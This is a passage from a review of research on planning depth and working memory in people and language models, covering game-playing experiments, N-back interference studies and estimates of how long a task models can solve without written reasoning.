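Another 238 people read the rules and predicted how the games would turn out, without playing them. When the one-step model played about six games against itself for each set of rules, its results accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average predictions, compared with 65% for the deeper model. The 81% was close to the maximum possible given how consistent the data were. People may therefore imagine a few quick games from beginning to end, considering only one step at each turn. An imagined game could run for many moves while the player keeps only the current board in mind, so a small planning depth doesn't necessarily mean that people never think about the distant future.

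Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (2022), in *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, recorded the moves people considered instead of inferring them. Each of 915 people looked for a winning move in one of ten positions from games where players try to make a row of pieces. They could try out moves for both sides on a practice board before answering. An efficient search program needed to examine 49 moves for the easiest position and 97,098 for the hardest. People tried an average of only 21 to 40 moves, with no clear relation to difficulty. Their success rate fell by a factor of two or three, while the program's work increased about 2,000-fold.

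People limited their search by favoring squares that belonged to several promising lines and concentrating on lines through their own last move. This narrow focus made them more likely to miss the opponent's winning moves, but it did better than a wider focus in most of the researchers' simulations. It might also avoid the delays that Garavan found when people switched between items in working memory, although the experiment did not test this. The participants were paid online workers, who may have wanted to finish quickly, so they might have searched more for higher stakes.

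### Whether expertise replaces search or lengthens it

The familiar patterns, or chunks, that help chess masters remember positions could reduce their need to search by bringing good moves to mind, but could also let them search further by making imagined positions easier to hold in memory. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes the question of whether expertise depends mostly on recognition or on look-ahead as an important debate in both psychology and AI.

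The most detailed evidence comes from a simpler game. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied people trying to get four pieces in a row on a board of four by nine squares. Their model scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, then explores the most promising sequence of moves. It discards moves that look poor and sometimes overlooks a pattern. When fitted to each of 40 players, the model predicted about 41% of the moves left out of the fitting. Versions without look-ahead or without oversights did worse. The model's searches also partly predicted how long people thought and, in another ten players, where they looked. Together, the moves, thinking times and gaze are stronger evidence of search than the moves alone.

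In a learning experiment, 30 people played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session, or one step between the first session and the last. Their strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, a rating system also used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Changes in how people valued the patterns lowered their strength by about seven points. The researchers also analyzed 1,000 people with at least 100 games on a phone app. These players' depth and the quality of their evaluations, which had started at a lower level, also increased with experience.

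In both groups, the increase in depth was not due to slower play. The app players looked further ahead as their evaluations improved, whereas the plan-until-habit model would suggest that people look less far ahead as their stored values become more accurate. Practice therefore seems to deepen search at first, perhaps because players learn to recognize useful patterns and can then imagine later positions more easily. But a hundred games is far too few to make someone a master, so this study cannot show whether recognition later replaces search.

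The model's estimates of four to six moves may be too high. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that people have concrete plans for only the first few of these moves, and that the model often continues searching after its choice has settled. People might also use patterns that the model lacks, which could make good evaluation look like deeper search. Estimated depth still increased with practice when the model was changed, but *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* notes that the important features of the game are hard to identify. In another experiment, the researchers gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth rose with the time limit, as it should if it measures planning, but people played no better. According to the model, they overlooked more patterns with more time.

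In chess, estimates of depth vary more. Eluchans and colleagues cite classic studies in which top players looked ahead by an average of 3.6 to 5.4 moves and a maximum of 6.8 to 9.1, as well as evidence that grandmasters can plan an average of 13.8 moves ahead. Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet argued in 2004 that stronger players search more and deeper, at least in positions complex enough to require it. This would help explain the differing estimates, because grandmasters have no reason to look far ahead in an easy position.

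Fast chess games offer another way to separate recognition from search, because players have less time to search. Bruce Burns reported in 2004 that results in blitz tournaments, where players get about five minutes for a whole game, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' overall ratings. He concluded that fast processes such as recognition explain much of the difference in skill. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to count blunders and reported in 2003 that 23 grandmasters made more and larger ones in rapid games than in slow games, which suggests that time to search matters even for experts.

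These results are compatible. If less time weakened every player by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect, however much search contributed to their play. Players who search well may also search quickly, which would also keep the correlation high. Burns's result is therefore weak evidence that recognition replaces search. Chabris and Hearst's result is better evidence that grandmasters still benefit from extra thought, though it cannot show whether they use the time to look deeper, consider more moves or check for mistakes.

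### Planning while working memory is busy

None of these experiments directly tests whether working memory limits how far people plan. A better test is to occupy part of a person's working memory while they plan. In 1996, Trevor Robbins and colleagues had chess players do a second task while looking for the best move in tactical positions. Repeating a word, which blocks rehearsal, had no effect on their choices. Their choices got worse when they entered a pattern on a keypad, which occupies memory for locations, or produced random letters, which requires constant attention.

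Choosing chess moves therefore seems to depend on spatial memory and attention but not on silent speech. The second tasks affected strong players as much as weak ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts choose moves by recognition alone. However, the random-letter task makes such broad demands on attention that it could interfere with nearly any difficult activity. The researchers also measured only the quality of the moves, not how far ahead the players had looked.

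Blindfold chess puts a different load on memory, because players have to remember the whole position. Chabris and Hearst found that grandmasters made no more blunders in rapid blindfold games than in ordinary rapid games. For these players, remembering the board seems to interfere little with analyzing it, probably because they can store familiar patterns in long-term memory. This supports the idea that chunking frees working memory for search, but only in a game that the players have studied for years.

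Ross Otto and colleagues reported a more direct effect on planning in 2013. In their task, a first choice usually led to one of two second choices, each of which might bring a reward. Someone who plans considers where the first choice is likely to lead, while someone relying on habit repeats whatever was last followed by a reward. When people also had to do a demanding memory task, their choices looked less like planning and more like habit. This is fairly good evidence that planning needs some of the same resources as working memory. But the task requires only two steps, so we can infer little from it about whether more capacity would let someone look six steps ahead instead of four.

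Huys and colleagues' results also suggest that earlier steps use up resources. When a problem had three moves, people often accepted a large loss to reach a larger gain. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, people tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain. A full working memory could explain this, but so could the chance, in their model, that the search stops at each step, which makes distant rewards count for less even if memory never fills up.

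A correlation between memory span and planning depth would be similarly hard to interpret. People with larger spans might look further ahead because they can hold more positions in mind, or because they concentrate better, make fewer slips or learn the task faster. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the number of items people hold while planning, estimate depth under each load, and check that people evaluate single positions equally well under every load. There is reasonably strong evidence that planning draws on working memory, but only weak evidence that the number of items people can hold determines how many steps ahead they plan.

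## Memory-load experiments on language models

A language model's context keeps every word of the prompt, so a model cannot forget an item the way a person might. Yet some models make humanlike memory errors. They do worse as they have to track more items, and they confuse items that are similar or appeared close together. Researchers can trace these errors far more precisely in a model than in a person.

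### The N-back task

The most detailed evidence comes from the N-back task, in which a person or model judges whether each letter matches the one N places earlier. If N is two and the letters are r, t, k, r, the last r does not match, because the letter two places earlier is t. But it is easy to mistake for a match, because r also appeared three places earlier. Psychologists call this a lure.

Counting correct answers can be misleading, since someone who always answers "no match" will usually be right if matches are rare. Researchers therefore use a measure of sensitivity:

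d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of matches that the model labels "match", and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it labels "match". The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit rate of 90% with a false-alarm rate of 10% gives a d′ of 2.56, while rates of 60% and 40% give 0.51. Always answering "no match" gives zero.

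*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) applied the n-back task to language models and suggested measuring their working-memory capacity by the value of N at which performance drops. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) questioned this measure, finding that weaker models score badly at least partly because they misunderstand the task or stop following it partway through.

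### Finding the right letter and misreading it

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families on the n-back task, in which each letter must be compared with the one N places earlier. Each model saw a one-sentence instruction, three solved examples and a sequence of 24 letters that included four lures. The prompt showed the correct answers for earlier letters, so mistakes could not build up. Median d′, a measure of how well a model tells matches from non-matches, fell from 2.57 at one back to 0.91 at four back and 0.52 at six back. At two back, the median model accepted as matches 79% of the lures that were one place off, but only 4% of other non-matches. Few models had drifted to an easier task, since the answers fitted the correct value of N better than any other in 76 of 90 combinations of model and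 N.

Such errors have two main explanations. Attention gives each earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to one. If a model cannot distinguish neighboring positions sharply, some of the weight falls on the lure and the model reads the wrong letter. Alternatively, attention may find the right letter, but traces of other letters interfere with the decision.

To separate these explanations, Gong examined the attention heads, the parts of each layer that compute separate sets of weights. Gong ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the target, the letter N places back, and copied one head's output from one run into the other. If this shifted the answer, the head mattered for the task. Gong then checked where the five most important heads attended when a model missed a true match. They attended mainly to a neighboring letter on only 16% of misses at two back, 7% at three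 back and 8% at four back. On most misses, they attended to the target. Sometimes their output already favored the wrong answer, and sometimes it favored the right one but later layers lost it.

On lures, the heads usually attended to the wrong place. Gong argues that they attend to whichever earlier letter matches the current one, which on a lure trial is the lure. Rejecting it also requires information about how far back it appeared. Gong trained a probe on the residual stream to tell true matches from lures, and scored both the probe and the models' own answers by how often they ranked a random match above a random lure. Guessing would give 50%. At two back, the models' answers scored 63% and the probe about 100%. At three back, the scores were 58% and 98%. The probe also identified 95% of the lures that the models had wrongly accepted at two back.

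To test the two explanations causally, Gong also changed the models' activations and measured the effect at two, three and four back:

| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Replace the output of the ten most important heads with its average | −0.93 |
| Sharpen the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the letter identity of every earlier item except the target | +0.60 |
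| Remove an equally large random part of the activations instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter identity instead | −1.54 |

Letter identity here means the directions in the residual stream that distinguish the 20 letters from one another. Removing half of the other items' letter identity improved performance in 42 of 43 cases. False alarms fell from about 20–30% to about 10%, while hits hardly changed. After this removal, the largest model scored higher at three back (3.38) than it normally did at two back (2.42).

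Gong explains the difference between the two remedies with a simple model, which we can write as

d′ = (S − (1 − α)B) / √((1 − α)²D² + Z²).

S is the strength of the correct signal, B is how far lures push non-matches towards "match", D is the random variation caused by other letters, Z is all other noise, and α is the share of the other letters' identity that the researcher removes. For example, if S is 3 and B, D and Z are each 1, removing half raises d′ from 1.41 to 2.24. Sharpening one head removes only the interference through that head, which is little if the head already attends mostly to the target. Under the model, complete removal should raise d′ the most, but in the experiment it raised d′ by only 0.46, less than removing half did.

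These results locate the limit in readout, the step that turns available information into a decision. The intervention is convincing evidence because removing the suspected cause improved performance, while a random removal had no effect. It is not a practical fix, though, because the researcher has to know which letter is the target.

The models were also small and fairly old, with at most 14 billion parameters. The larger ones spread the task over more heads, but removing interference helped them even more. By contrast, *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* reports that all nine of its models, including one with 8 billion parameters, had near-perfect scores on one-, two- and three-back. The decline must therefore depend on the model or on how researchers present the task.

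The transformer design does not force this limit either. Gong trained tiny transformers on N-back alone. Those with two layers, a residual stream and a suitable way of encoding position did well at every N from one to six. The larger models have enough layers to solve the task, but their general training did not make them reliable at it.

### Outdated values

Interference also affects a simpler task that involves no counting back. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat". The models then had to give the latest value of each category. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, each doubling lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. The largest models declined more slowly and still did fairly well at 400 updates.

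Most errors were earlier values of the same category, though models under heavy load also produced values that had never appeared. To test whether long prompts caused the errors, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly all values right when reporting two categories, but less than 5% when reporting all 46.

Telling the models to forget earlier values barely helped, and errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. A fake exchange in which the model seemed to have already answered the question, followed by a new request, worked much better. With this method, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. Wang and Sun contrast these results with experiments on people, whose accuracy levels off as outdated items accumulate and who can deliberately set such items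 aside.

Their tests ended in May 2025, but newer models have had similar trouble. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, showed 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first or the latest value. When each category had 300 values, average accuracy was 25% for the first and 3% for the latest. All 39 models recalled first values better over the whole range of loads. People in comparable experiments usually show the opposite pattern, with new information disrupting memory of old information more than the reverse, although this depends on the task.

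The gap between recalling first values and latest values varied widely across models. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. Since a transformer can be almost equally good at both, interference from old values looks more like a weakness that training can reduce than a fixed limit.

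### Running totals and long lists of rules

Wang and Sun's models only had to select a value, but a search often has to calculate new ones. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models the starting scores of three people and a list of gains, losses and transfers, then asked for one person's final score. The models could output at most 16 tokens and were told to give only the number. They got 85% of single-step sums right but only 32% of problems with three, five or seven updates. Accuracy fell further on longer lists, to 0.8% at 100 updates. When the models were allowed to write out their steps, accuracy on the three-to-seven-update problems rose to 88%.

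Some of the low scores were caused by the limit on response length, not by memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 because it began to explain its answer and ran out of tokens every time. With a higher limit, it scored 60 out of 60. GPT-5.2 got 56 right even under the original limit. Hou and colleagues therefore warn against treating these scores as a fixed capacity. But cut-off answers cannot explain the failure on the longest lists, where 329 of 360 responses contained a single number and only three were correct.

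The limited depth of a forward pass does not fully explain this failure either. The order of the updates does not affect the final score, so a model can add them in parallel, and fixed-depth circuits can add long columns of numbers. Interference may be part of the problem. In one control, the updates never changed the score in question, so the model only had to copy the starting value. Of the 95 single-number answers that nine of the models gave to these questions, 86 were wrong.

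Written steps helped here but not in Wang and Sun's task, where models that wrote a chain of thought did no better than their ordinary counterparts in three of four comparisons. A likely reason is that writing a running total replaces many updates with one number, whereas a model reasoning about which value came last must still pick that value out from the others.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested how many instructions GPT-4o mini can follow at once. The model received a meaningless text and a list of rules, each for replacing one word with another. Across 2,958 requests, it could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19.

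The rules stayed in this model's context, so the fair comparison is with a person who has the list on paper. The result therefore doesn't show that the model has nine times the working memory of a person with four chunks. The figure also depends on the text and the chosen accuracy, and it describes one older model. Kutomanov cites a 2025 test in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report, and the best included 68% of them. Kutomanov also cites a study in which models had to follow requirements scattered through a conversation. Repeating them all at the end raised the share the models met by 22 percentage points, so part of the difficulty was finding the requirements.

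### Matching colors to shapes

Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, showed an early sign of the same problem. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models to look for a green circle among red ones. The models always answered correctly, even with 50 other objects. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. They also counted up to about five objects reliably but did much worse with six or more. People show similar limits when they see a picture only briefly.

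The green L is hard to find because the model must connect the right color to the right shape, which psychologists call binding. Errors depended on the similarity of the objects as well as their number. Models counted best when every object had its own color and shape, as we would expect if similar objects interfere with each other. Frankland, Webb, Cohen and their colleagues attribute this to the reusable codes in their theory of human capacity. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) later found that such models use an object's location to tie its features together, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism.

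The best newer models now do well on the original test. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) had models look for a red T among 32 letters, where neither color nor shape alone was enough to identify it. GPT-4o did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time. GPT-5.5 wrote about five more reasoning tokens for each additional letter when the target was present, but hardly any more when color alone was enough. People's search times increase in a similar way.

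People spend almost three times as long per letter when the target is absent as when it is present, because they have to check every letter, but GPT-5.5 spent less effort per letter when it was absent. Claude Opus 4.8 typically wrote only about five tokens, so a model does not always need to write out a serial search to find the letter.

Models now differ widely in how many objects they can count. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that the number they could count with 80% accuracy ranged from three for Grok 4.20 to about 150 for two Gemini models. The Gemini models used hundreds of hidden reasoning tokens even when asked for only a number, so they were not counting at a glance. Strong models still fail on harder pictures. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting tangled loops, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while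 three people averaged 96%. These puzzles require much more than binding, so the failures do not show that interference is still the cause.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether working serially removes the interference in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. They trained one version of a Qwen model to count objects directly and another to write down each object's coordinates first. Both learned to count up to ten objects. On pictures with 11 to 15 objects, the direct version's accuracy dropped to zero for the larger counts, while the version that wrote coordinates still did well.

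They also examined the model Molmo, whose attention moved from one object to the next as it wrote their coordinates. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later one, Molmo carried on from the later object and skipped those in between. This is good causal evidence of a serial routine, and it supports Frankland and colleagues' claim that a system with reusable codes can avoid interference by taking items one at a time. But Molmo's developers had already trained it to point, and it was searching a picture rather than a set of plans.

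### An agent with four memory entries

Researchers can remove a model's access to earlier text if the context window makes its memory too good to simulate a person's. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* describes an agent that reads the material once, saves notes in at most four labeled entries, and then answers from those notes alone. It can overwrite or delete an entry to make room. The researchers tested nine models with and without this restriction and compared them with 50 people on ten memory tasks.

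Without the four-entry limit, every model could repeat 20 digits perfectly, while people managed 6.9 on average. With the limit, the models' scores became much more like people's on digit span, N-back and word recognition. The effect was less consistent for questions about a passage, and on one of these tasks the limit did not make Claude Opus 4.6 any more human-like. This is unsurprising, because an entry could contain a free-form summary, which may hold far more than a human chunk.

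Even where a limit of four entries brought the agent's scores close to people's, its errors remained different. The agent often left off the end of a list, which people rarely did. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time and the agent 94% of the time.

### When a memory error would disrupt a search

Gong's study shows why similar error curves are weak evidence of a similar mechanism. Imprecise attention and interference would both lower performance as N grows and cause errors on lures. Gong could separate them only by examining and changing the models' activations. Nobody can do this to a person's working memory with the same precision, so the parallel with interference theories of human memory is plausible but unproven. People and models also handle outdated values differently, which suggests that they do not share a mechanism.

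During a search, a planner who compares each new plan with the best one so far needs the latest best price, but every improvement leaves another outdated price behind. This closely resembles Wang and Sun's task. The same problem affects the rule for searching a maze with written notes. A person working on paper erases a letter when backing out of a corridor, but a model that writes a chain of thought can normally only add to it, so old turns stay in the context and can interfere with the current ones. Writing out the full current route after each change might help, as might a memory that the model can overwrite, like the agent's four entries.

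A chess program that picks a move directly from the current board avoids the problem because it does not need the values of moves it considered earlier. A search can also avoid it by keeping important information in a form that is easy to read, such as a position on a board. A model could therefore plan well despite a poor N-back score, and a good score would not show that it searches. None of these experiments varied a model's memory load while it planned, and the research on people has the same gap.

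## Tests of language models without chain of thought

Most models in the running-total experiment failed when they had to reply with only a number, and models up to GPT-4o found plans only four or five steps deep within one forward pass. Newer models can do far more without writing out their reasoning. To measure how much, researchers need a way to stop models from writing it out and a scale that covers tasks as different as mathematics and chess.

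### Making a model answer at once

The simplest way to test a model without chain of thought is to ask it to answer immediately. Researchers testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra told it that it was in "immediate-recall mode", that it should not plan or check anything, and that its first token should be the final answer. Because OpenAI trains such models to reason before they reply, the researchers also set the reasoning effort to low and confirmed that the model had used no reasoning tokens.

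Another method is to write the beginning of the model's reply. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) began the replies of Anthropic's models with "Answer:", so that the number had to come next. Greenblatt also put ten example problems in the prompt, each followed only by its answer.

A model that answers in one token can't write out steps before it answers. Longer answers are harder to control because the model can use the early parts to work out the later ones, as it can when writing the lines of a computer program.

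### From solving times to a time horizon

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the largest study of this kind, the same team's June 2026 paper *Think Fast*. The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, puzzles and other tasks. To compare the tasks, they estimated how long each question takes a person who has a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the team ran small trials for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of human times.

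A model's no-CoT time horizon is the human solving time of tasks that it gets right half the time without written reasoning. To find it, researchers fit a curve in which success falls as the human time rises:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s).

Here t is the human solving time, h is the horizon and s is the steepness of the curve. If h is 3 minutes and s is 0.5, the model correctly answers half of the questions that take people 3 minutes, about 76% of those that take 18 seconds, and about 24% of those that take 30 minutes.

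A three-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model fails at every longer task, or that it does what a person does in three minutes. A computer can find the owner of a phone number instantly, while someone with a printed directory might need days, but we wouldn't say the computer had done days of reasoning.

Ward and colleagues used a second scale, based on how much another model had to write to answer each question. OpenAI's o3-mini tried each question eight times with a chain of thought, and the researchers took the smallest number of reasoning tokens in any successful attempt. This number is probably closer than the first scale to the number of steps a question needs, at least for a system that reasons in text.

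On these scales, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. The time horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. METR, which evaluates AI models, had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues report that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the later gains came from written reasoning. If models got better at search during those years, they seem to have done much of that search in text.

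These figures may underestimate how well models reason without writing, because a model trained to write before it answers may do badly when it faces the unfamiliar task of answering immediately. They may also be too high, because some questions test factual recall. Ward and colleagues think their results mostly reflect reasoning, but imperfectly. The horizon is also very uncertain, and the interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 50 seconds to about an hour.

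### An estimate for GPT-6 Astra

Ward and colleagues projected a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. GPT-6 Astra came out three months after their paper and probably exceeded the 2028 projection on release. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up to *Think Fast*, reports Astra's results on 37 of the benchmarks. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. The comparison is not exact, because Astra had a different prompt and only one attempt at each question instead of eight.

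The test was too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks and did almost as well on tasks that take people longer. The curve fitted to its results on the short-answer benchmarks was therefore almost flat, with a horizon of 2.5 hours and a steepness of 0.276. By the formula above, this curve predicts that Astra would succeed on 65% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 35% of tasks that take them 25 hours. When a curve is this flat, a small change in the data can move the horizon by hours, and the researchers could not find an upper limit for Astra's.

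To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten invented benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would get every question on them wrong. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's scores barely varied gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards the tasks Astra does best. They concluded that the true figure is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. At the old rate of progress, going from 3 minutes to 19 would have taken about 2.7 years.

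A commenter on the post objected to the invented scores of zero because the researchers' own curve doesn't predict them. The objection is serious, since the curve fitted to the real data predicts a success rate of about 52% on two-hour tasks and 27% on 96-hour tasks. The estimate also depends on how many benchmarks the researchers invent. If the shortest invented tasks take two hours, adding one benchmark gives a median estimate of 1.1 hours, adding three gives 39 minutes, and adding 20 gives 16 minutes.

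The researchers replied that the curve is uninformative when a model gets nearly everything right. They also pointed out that Astra does badly on some puzzles that people solve quickly, so it would presumably fail at longer versions. That seems likely for puzzles, but less likely for tasks on which Astra makes almost no mistakes. Another comment suggested that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that if it had one, it would be above 8 minutes, which seems the safest reading of the data.

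A horizon for a single type of task is easier to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured horizons for competition mathematics of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The follow-up to *Think Fast* found a similar horizon of 24 minutes, with a range of 17 to 41, for its own set of competition problems.

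The institute warned that its figure might be inflated because Astra might have seen some of the problems and answers in training. Greenblatt describes a way to check for this, which is to see whether a model does worse on harder problems. On several well-known sets of competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90% right without reasoning and did no worse on the harder ones, which suggests that it remembered the answers. In the follow-up's set, Astra did worse on problems that took people longer, so it probably hadn't memorized the whole set, although it could still have remembered some of the answers.

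These results are all for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026. OpenAI has since announced a successor in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so they do not establish the limit for the newest systems.

### Why some puzzles remain hard

Astra's results differ greatly between tasks. In the table, the last column gives the horizon for each task separately.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
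|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% | Too high to measure |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Hashing | 4% | 20% | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

Astra may be better at following a chain than at searching with backtracking. In a chain of lookups, each result determines the next step. In sudoku, a solver may try a number, find several steps later that it is wrong, and have to go back. KenKen is similar, but the numbers in each outlined group must also produce a given result, such as a sum of 11. This explanation is an inference from scores on benchmarks that were not designed to test it.

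The evidence that search is harder for Astra looks somewhat stronger when measured by horizon than the raw scores suggest. Astra scores high on chess puzzles and the Tower of London, which both require looking ahead, but the percentages partly reflect how long the problems take people to solve. People solve the Tower of London problems quickly, so a score of 70% corresponds to a horizon of only 17 seconds, which is shorter than the one for sudoku. Astra's horizon is below two minutes on all four tasks that seem to need search.

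Hashing is an exception. A hash function scrambles its input through a fixed series of operations, with no choices or backtracking, yet Astra got only 20% right. One possible reason is that errors build up. For example, if a hash took ten operations and a model got each one right 85% of the time, it would get the final answer right only about 20% of the time.

Another possible reason is that some chains can be shortened. If a network joined neighboring links in parallel, as in the method for tracking cups, ten lookups would need only about four rounds. A good hash function mixes its input so thoroughly that its steps are hard to combine in this way. The important difference might be between work a network can do in parallel and work it has to do in order, rather than between chains and search. This is also an inference, but it would explain the low score on hashing. It would also mean that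 Astra's perfect score on ten lookups doesn't prove that it carried out ten steps in sequence.

Researchers could separate these explanations by testing Astra on two kinds of sudoku matched for the number of steps, one that needs only forced moves and one that needs trial and error. If backtracking is the problem, Astra should do much worse on the second kind. Researchers could also vary the number of rounds in the hash function to see how quickly errors build up.

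### Adding one step at a time

Rohan Subramani tested how many facts Astra could combine without a chain of thought. Subramani wrote questions in which each part depends on the answer to the one before, and left the solutions out of the post so that future models would not train on them. To answer one question, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number.

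Subramani then added steps needed to identify the starting point. In the second version, the model first has to work out which national capital lies farthest downstream on the Danube. The third version refers to the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and the fourth refers to Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace. The steps after identifying the capital stay the same.

| Starting point | Extra steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
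|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 0 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 1 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 2 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | 3 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The decline from 100% to 20% is large but uneven. The difference between 70% and 62% is four answers out of 50, which could easily be chance. The third extra step seems to have reduced accuracy far more than the second, even though Einstein's birthplace is not an obscure fact. This suggests that the length of the chain matters as well as the difficulty of each fact, possibly because every extra step at the beginning leaves fewer layers for the rest.

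Guessing might explain some of the correct answers. Most surnames have about four to ten letters, so a model that skipped straight to the last step would have perhaps one chance in seven of naming the right element. Astra's 20% on the longest version is not far above that, but guessing can't explain its scores of 70% and 62%.

The number of steps alone doesn't predict accuracy either. Another question was to name the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain in sake. Instead of naming sake, a longer version described it as the national drink of a country with a certain flag. Astra answered both versions correctly every time, while Sol scored 0% on the first and 5% on the second. Subramani's rough estimate is that when at least one step needs a fairly rare fact, Astra can manage four or five steps and Sol two or three. Subramani ran 24 prompts,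 with 540 attempts per model, and describes the study as less systematic than the work on time horizons.

A model may fail a question that combines several facts because it cannot recall one of them, even if it can combine them. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) reports a study by Google Research and the Technion, an Israeli university, in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested but could not recall about a third without extra reasoning. A model with a two-thirds chance of recalling each fact would recall four in a row only about 20% of the time, so it would usually fail a question that needed all four, even if combining them were easy. In Subramani's test, Astra's perfect score on the Belgrade question shows that it could reliably recall the facts in the last part. To find out whether it had trouble recalling the earlier facts, someone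 would have to ask it for each one separately, under the same conditions.

Subramani also gave both models one coded message with its solution and asked them to decode another. Neither succeeded in 20 attempts. Unlike the other questions, this task requires the model to discover the rule, perhaps by trying several, before applying it. The result fits the idea that search is harder than following a chain, but a single puzzle is very little evidence.

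Subramani says people who knew the facts could probably answer all the element questions within two minutes. Astra often fails on the longer ones, but it solves half of the mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes. A time horizon measured in minutes is therefore a poor guide to how many dependent steps a model can take.

### What filler tokens add

Researchers can also give a model more room to compute without letting it write any reasoning. They insert filler tokens, which have no useful content, between a question and its answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. The model reads these tokens but doesn't choose them, so they can't contain written reasoning.

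Filler tokens can still help because the network computes something at every position. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog explains that each filler position can attend to the question and process it, and that the final position can then use attention to retrieve the results. Filler before the question would not help, because those positions cannot attend to later text.

Greenblatt tested whether adding filler text or repeating the problem helps models answer without chain of thought, using 907 fairly easy competition problems. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right when it answered immediately and 51% when the prompt included a count to 300. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as numbers. Repeating the problem five times also raised the score to 51%. On generated arithmetic problems, a count to 100 raised the model's score from 47% to 59%.

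GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no clear gain on the arithmetic problems from either repetition or filler. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 53% to 68% when the prompt repeated the problem ten times, but fell to 32% with filler. Greenblatt estimates that repetition increases the time horizon about 1.3-fold for models that can use it. The gains might come entirely from better arithmetic, since nearly all the problems contain some.

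Filler helped Astra more on competition mathematics than on hashing. In the follow-up to *Think Fast*, 500 filler numbers raised its mathematics score by about 12 points, from 77% to nearly 90%. Its largest gain on hashing was 4.5 points, with 1,000 filler numbers. On a benchmark that tests strategic reasoning with numerical answers, ten filler numbers lowered its score by 14 points.

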